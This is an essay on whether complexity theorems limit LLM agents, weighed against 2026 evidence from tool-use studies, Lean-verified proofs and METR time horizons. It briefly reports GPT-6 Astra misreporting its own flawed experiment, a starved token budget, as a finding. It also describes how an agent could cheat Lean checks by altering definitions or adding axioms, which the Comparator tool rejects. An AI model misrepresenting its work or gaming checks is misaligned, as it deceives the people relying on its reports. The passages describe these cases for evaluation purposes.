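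Merrill and Sabharwal assume a slightly altered transformer with a simplified form of attention, and let the precision of its numbers increase with the length of the computation. They prove that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. They warn that running so many forward passes is "likely intractable in practice" with a large model. At one token per step and 100 tokens a second, a billion-step calculation would take nearly four months. The Sikkas' doubts about reasoning models are reasonable if they mean that multiplying large matrices this way is very impractical, but Theorem 1 states that it is impossible.

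### The profession of John's mother

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou found a limit that is easier to connect with everyday questions. They studied function composition, which means looking up one fact and using it to look up another. For example, a prompt might list everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and ask for the profession of John's mother.

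Their proof concerns a single layer of a transformer and treats the problem as one of communication. For example, Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye can send only one message and doesn't know whom he will ask about, so she has to send her whole list. With n people and n possible professions, the list takes about n·log₂n bits.

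An attention layer leaves far less room for Faye's message. Each of its H attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism, compresses her list into d numbers and a total weight, where d is the number of values each head produces. If each number takes p bits, the message has H·(d+1)·p bits. When n·log₂n is larger than this, some lists of professions produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell them apart.

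With 24 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the message has about 50,000 bits, enough for about 4,100 people. With 10,000 people, Peng and colleagues' formula implies that the layer gets at least a fifth of random questions wrong.

Writing down the intermediate fact helps, because once the model has written that John's mother is Helen, only one lookup remains. Peng and colleagues show that a long chain of lookups still requires many such steps. They also point out that their composition result does not extend to several layers, and real models have dozens. For multi-layer models, they rely on unproved conjectures like those behind the first row of Merrill and Sabharwal's table, and they call such results "mere warnings".

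*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) later gave the first proof for several layers that does not rely on a conjecture. It shows that a model with L layers cannot carry out a certain chain of L lookups if the lists are long enough. But for a two-layer model with the same heads as in the example above, the formula guarantees failure only when n has about 1,200 digits. The theorem shows that a limit exists, but it does not predict when a real model will make mistakes.

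### A hierarchy theorem for language models

In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved something much closer to what the Sikkas had wanted. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* shows that even a slight increase in the number of reasoning tokens lets transformers solve more problems. For example, some problems are solvable with about n^2.1 tokens but not with n². The three describe the result as the first hierarchy theorem for chain-of-thought computation.

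The proof shows how much the Sikkas' two sentences leave out. The usual proof of the time hierarchy theorem needs a program that can simulate any other. Le and colleagues explain that transformers have no clear equivalent, because a transformer has no natural way to read a description of another transformer and run it.

They start instead from the fact that transformers and Turing machines can imitate each other. This gives only a crude result, that t⁹ tokens are more powerful than t. To sharpen it, they use padding, adding meaningless symbols to a problem to make its input longer. The number of steps stays almost the same but becomes smaller relative to the input length. If a slight increase in tokens never helped with the padded problems, a somewhat larger increase would never help with the original ones. Repeating this argument would eventually contradict the crude result.

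This result supports the Sikkas' general idea that a model with limited computation cannot solve everything. But the limit is on the number of tokens, and raising it increases what the model can do, which is the opposite of what the Sikkas suspected about reasoning models. Like the original time hierarchy theorem, the result does not show that any particular office task is beyond the limit.

### Memory and tools

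hwayne wrote that a language model can eventually solve any decidable problem, meaning any problem that some program can always settle in a finite time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the catch. Transformers are Turing-complete, so they can in principle carry out any procedure a computer can, but this may take unlimited time and memory. A real model can consider only a limited number of tokens at once. Earlier work that *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) reviews found that an agent's power depends on the external memory attached to the model and on how the agent manages what the model sees.

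Not every tool adds power in this sense. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) found that tools with a fixed amount of memory added almost nothing to the kinds of problem recurrent models could solve. These models are not transformers, and they process text with a fixed amount of internal memory. Even one very simple tool with unlimited memory made them Turing-complete.

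A tool can be useful even if it only does what the model could already do. An ordinary program can multiply two large matrices in seconds, while the model would have to write a billion tokens to do it. Theorem 1 has no exception for agents that use such tools, but Vishal Sikka made one when he told Levy that the paper was about a "pure LLM".

The software company ServiceNow used this distinction to defend its products. According to Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, ServiceNow executive Amit Zavery said that the Sikkas' conclusions did not apply to the company's agents because those agents rely less on a language model. The company also pointed to its 20 years of experience and 80 billion workflows. ServiceNow has an obvious interest in saying so, and past workflows do not give a model more computation. But if conventional software carries out most of the steps,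 Zavery is right that customers can infer little about the whole product from a limit on the model.

Tools and repeated calls still use computing resources. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculated how much model use, memory and checking an agent needs. In a 1,000-step task where each step needs only the 100-symbol result of the previous one, an agent that gives the model just that result supplies about 100,000 symbols in total, while one that repeats the whole history every time supplies about 50 million. Zhao and colleagues also proved that, for a family of tasks in which an early mistake leaves no later sign, an agent without feedback has to repeat each step more often as the task gets longer. A perfect check after each step removes the need for this extra repetition. This is a sound argument for Vishal Sikka's advice to surround models with other software,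 and it doesn't depend on his theorem.

### Limits that apply to every computer

Some limits remain however many tokens or tools a model has. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will stop or run forever. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses undecidable problems like this one to prove that any language model must fail on infinitely many inputs. Agents meet such questions, for instance when a programmer asks whether a loop will end. But ordinary software has the same limit, so programmers settle for tools that answer in most cases and report when they can't.

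Infinitely many failures can also be very rare. A model that failed only on prompts longer than a trillion tokens would fail on infinitely many prompts, but no user would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough training data can bring the probability of a hallucination close to zero, even though the theoretical result still holds. They therefore reject such theorems as an explanation for the errors people see in practice.

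### What survives

The Sikkas could have proved a more modest theorem. A model limited to T tokens, including its reasoning, cannot carry out a calculation that needs more operations than it can perform while writing those tokens. It might still give the right answer from memory, by a shortcut or by luck. The limit holds for any model, however well its developers train it, but it follows directly from the definitions, without the time hierarchy theorem.

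The proof is most useful when a model answers with little or no reasoning. A user who asks for the result of a long calculation and gets only a number has good reason to doubt that the model did the work. To apply the proof to longer jobs, someone would have to estimate how much computation the task needs and compare that with what the model and its tools can provide.

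## What AI agents did in 2026

The January claim that AI agents faced a hard limit could be understood in three ways. The first is that a language model can do only a fixed amount of computation in a single forward pass, which is true. The second is that agents also have a fixed limit, even when they write out long reasoning, run programs and save their results. The Sikkas claimed this in Theorem 1, and most of the headlines were about it. The third is that agents make too many mistakes for ordinary work, as Vishal Sikka suggested to Levy.

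Evidence about one of these claims may have little to do with the others. Tests in which a model has to answer at once provide evidence about the forward pass. If an agent with tools solves a very hard problem, that is evidence against a low limit on what agents can do, but the agent may have failed at a hundred others and may still be unreliable. An agent that gets an easy task wrong is unreliable even if it had far more computation than the task needed.

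### Answering at once

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a September 2026 test in which GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought ("CoT"). It scored 100% on arithmetic but 31% on sudoku and 20% on hashing, in which a fixed series of steps scrambles an input. It also scored 100% on chains of up to ten lookups. Peng and colleagues had studied this kind of question, using the example of finding the profession of John's mother. Their theorems guarantee failure only when the lists being searched are long enough.

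The testers then added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the prompts as filler. The numbers were irrelevant to the problem but gave the model more tokens to process. With 500 numbers, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points on competition mathematics and about 4 on hashing. This supports the Sikkas' general idea that a model can fail for lack of computation. It also suggests that extra tokens can help, which they doubted.

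Agents seldom have to answer at once. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* proves that they can do things a model working alone cannot. No single transformer that rounds its numbers to a fixed precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning. Changing one digit in a very long expression affects the model's output so little that rounding can erase the difference. But an agent that stores its results in an outside memory and uses simple tools can carry out any procedure that a computer can.

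### A thousand sums

In October 2026, *Doing Less with More* (Garimella, Srivastava and Sheth, 2026) compared small language models with and without tools on 1,000 arithmetic expressions. The expressions, such as 78 × (186 − 172), came from a collection of simple word problems and averaged between one and two operations. In the direct test, the model had to reply with only a number. In the agent test, it could call four tools, for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, and had up to six turns to finish.

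The researchers ran each local model at two settings for how randomly it chose its words. The table gives the better score.

| Model | Answering directly | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Not scored, because it often ran out of time | 99.9% |
| Granite4-3B | 92.9% | 98.0% |
| Phi4-mini-3.8B | 82.0% | 66.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 74.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 44.6% | 8.0% |

The highest scores, 92.9% without tools and 99.9% with them, came from different models, so comparing them overstates how much tools helped. Only Granite4-3B improved with tools, by about five points.

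The other three did worse with tools. Phi4-mini never called one. The Llama models called them but then usually replied in a sentence, which Garimella and his colleagues marked as wrong even if the number was correct. In one run, 740 of the larger Llama model's 1,000 replies failed for this reason, and only 45 gave a wrong number. The study therefore measured both arithmetic and the ability to follow a strict instruction. Qwen2-Math, a model trained for mathematics, scored zero in the direct test because it never gave a number alone.

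A one-line call to the programming language Python got all 1,000 expressions right in seven thousandths of a second. Granite4-3B took two and a half minutes without tools and 19 minutes with them. Qwen3.5-4B took almost two hours, nearly a million times as long as Python. Garimella and colleagues recommend ordinary software for any task with a known, exact procedure. An agent makes sense only if the job also involves something a calculator can't do, such as working out what a customer is asking for.

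The Sikkas' theorem does not explain the wrong answers. The larger model in the table got about a quarter of these expressions wrong, though each needs only one or two operations. The Sikkas measured a Llama model of the same size, and it performs about 6.4 billion operations per token. The model in the table therefore had enough computation but had not learned to use it for exact arithmetic. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score, on a different set of questions, suggests that larger models can learn this.

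### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provided the strongest evidence against a low limit on agents. In January 2026, the month of Levy's column, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and Harmonic's Aristotle translated the proofs into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problems as low-hanging fruit. One of them turned out to be a question from a 2012 contest to select China's olympiad team.

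In May, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported a more systematic attempt. According to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026), their agent used language models to propose proof strategies and Lean to check each step. They ran it on all 353 statements of Erdős problems in a public Lean collection, and it resolved nine. But Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of those problems.

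For a harder test, Adamczewski and Bloom also chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and seemed the most interesting and difficult. They gave each model $300 and up to 72 hours per problem, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. These results are a useful corrective to the companies' announcements because, as the mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out, only successes get announced. But no person had solved these problems either, so the low scores do not show that agents are more limited than people.

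Much larger results followed. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's mathematicians announced on 8 September that 10,000 autonomous agents under their direction had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". This resolved a Millennium Prize Problem, which carries a $1 million prize. The proof passed verification in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

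On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had reported that Claude had made progress on a related problem but had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis itself, a failure that an observer at the time could easily have mistaken for a limit on Claude's abilities.

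MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what an agent can do with an expert than of what it can do unsupervised. By contrast, Torres's round-up in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

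### How Lean checked 17 million lines

The Sikkas argued that one agent cannot reliably check another's work on a hard enough task, and the Riemann proof is far too long for a language model to check in one reading. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, containing some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. At ten tokens a line, that would be about 170 million tokens, while the largest models the Sikkas mention can take in about a million.

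Lean's kernel, the small, ordinary program that checks proofs, has no such limit, and some of the checks on Alpöge's proof took many hours. Within two days, volunteers had compiled the whole archive and confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and contained no steps marked "sorry". Maier reports that Lean's own kernel and four other independently written kernels accepted every part, which makes it very unlikely that a false step was accepted because of a bug.

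The volunteers also had to confirm that Alpöge had proved the right statement. Software compared his final theorem with the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and people read Mathlib's definitions to make sure they matched the classical conjecture. The Lean and Mathlib communities then declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement quoted by Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

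These checks work even if the agent cheats, so the user doesn't have to trust the language model. An agent could change a definition so that a hard theorem becomes trivial, or add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator, a checking program that rejects both tricks. It compiles the agent's work in isolation, compares the theorem and its definitions with a trusted copy, and runs the proof through the kernel again.

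This fits Vishal Sikka's remark that other components can overcome the limits of a "pure LLM", since a language model with Lean attached can produce more trustworthy results than the model alone.

But Lean can't make a proof understandable. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean also can't check most office work, for the same reasons it can't check a history essay.

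### Tasks that take a person a week

For a broader range of work, the best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can take those people before the model's chance of completing it falls to 50%.

When the Wired article appeared, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January, Cotra had predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as a high estimate. By March she considered her prediction much too conservative, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6.

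Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is eight times the January figure, or three doublings in ten months.

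ErnestScribbler found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons more than twice as long or less than half as long, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying the horizon by the same amount may not represent the same progress each time. Fithian calculated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

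These figures measure tasks by how long they take people, not by their computational complexity, so they do not directly test the Sikkas' formula. They are evidence against Gizmodo's suggestion that agents were about to stop improving. They provide much less evidence about reliability, because a model still fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

### Failures of judgement

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers. This is much harder for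 tasks where success is slow to confirm or difficult to define.

Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it tried to automate its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

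In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a graph with too much information, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one. The models could also suggest promising research directions, but they struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. However, Hong and colleagues removed one simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including the two in the title, still fell short of the employee standard.

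The Sikkas' argument does not predict failures like these, because noticing that a token limit was too low or that a graph is cluttered does not require an enormous calculation. More computation might help agents avoid some of these mistakes, but no complexity theorem makes them unavoidable.

They also differ from the invented facts that Levy and Landymore discussed. Ethan Mollick, who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, found important areas where it was well behind people. But he wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that the gaps were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

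### Ramez Naam's objection to the charts

The day after Alpöge's announcement, the writer Ramez Naam published *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He accepted that AI's abilities were impressive, but argued that popular forecasts greatly overestimated the length of the tasks AI could complete in real research. He based this on figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies, where the work is messier than in a benchmark.

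Naam compared these figures with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores, this time requiring success on 80% of tasks. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He wrote that the gap was also widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He therefore rejected the idea that the charts pointed to imminent superintelligence.

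This is a better argument for caution about agents than the Sikkas' theorem, because it uses evidence from actual work. It also fits the results from Epoch AI and METR, in which models did best on clearly defined tasks. But Naam compared internal use with estimates and forecasts, so errors in those estimates may partly explain a large ratio. His figures also show OpenAI's horizon still growing, which is evidence of slower progress than forecast, not of a fixed limit.
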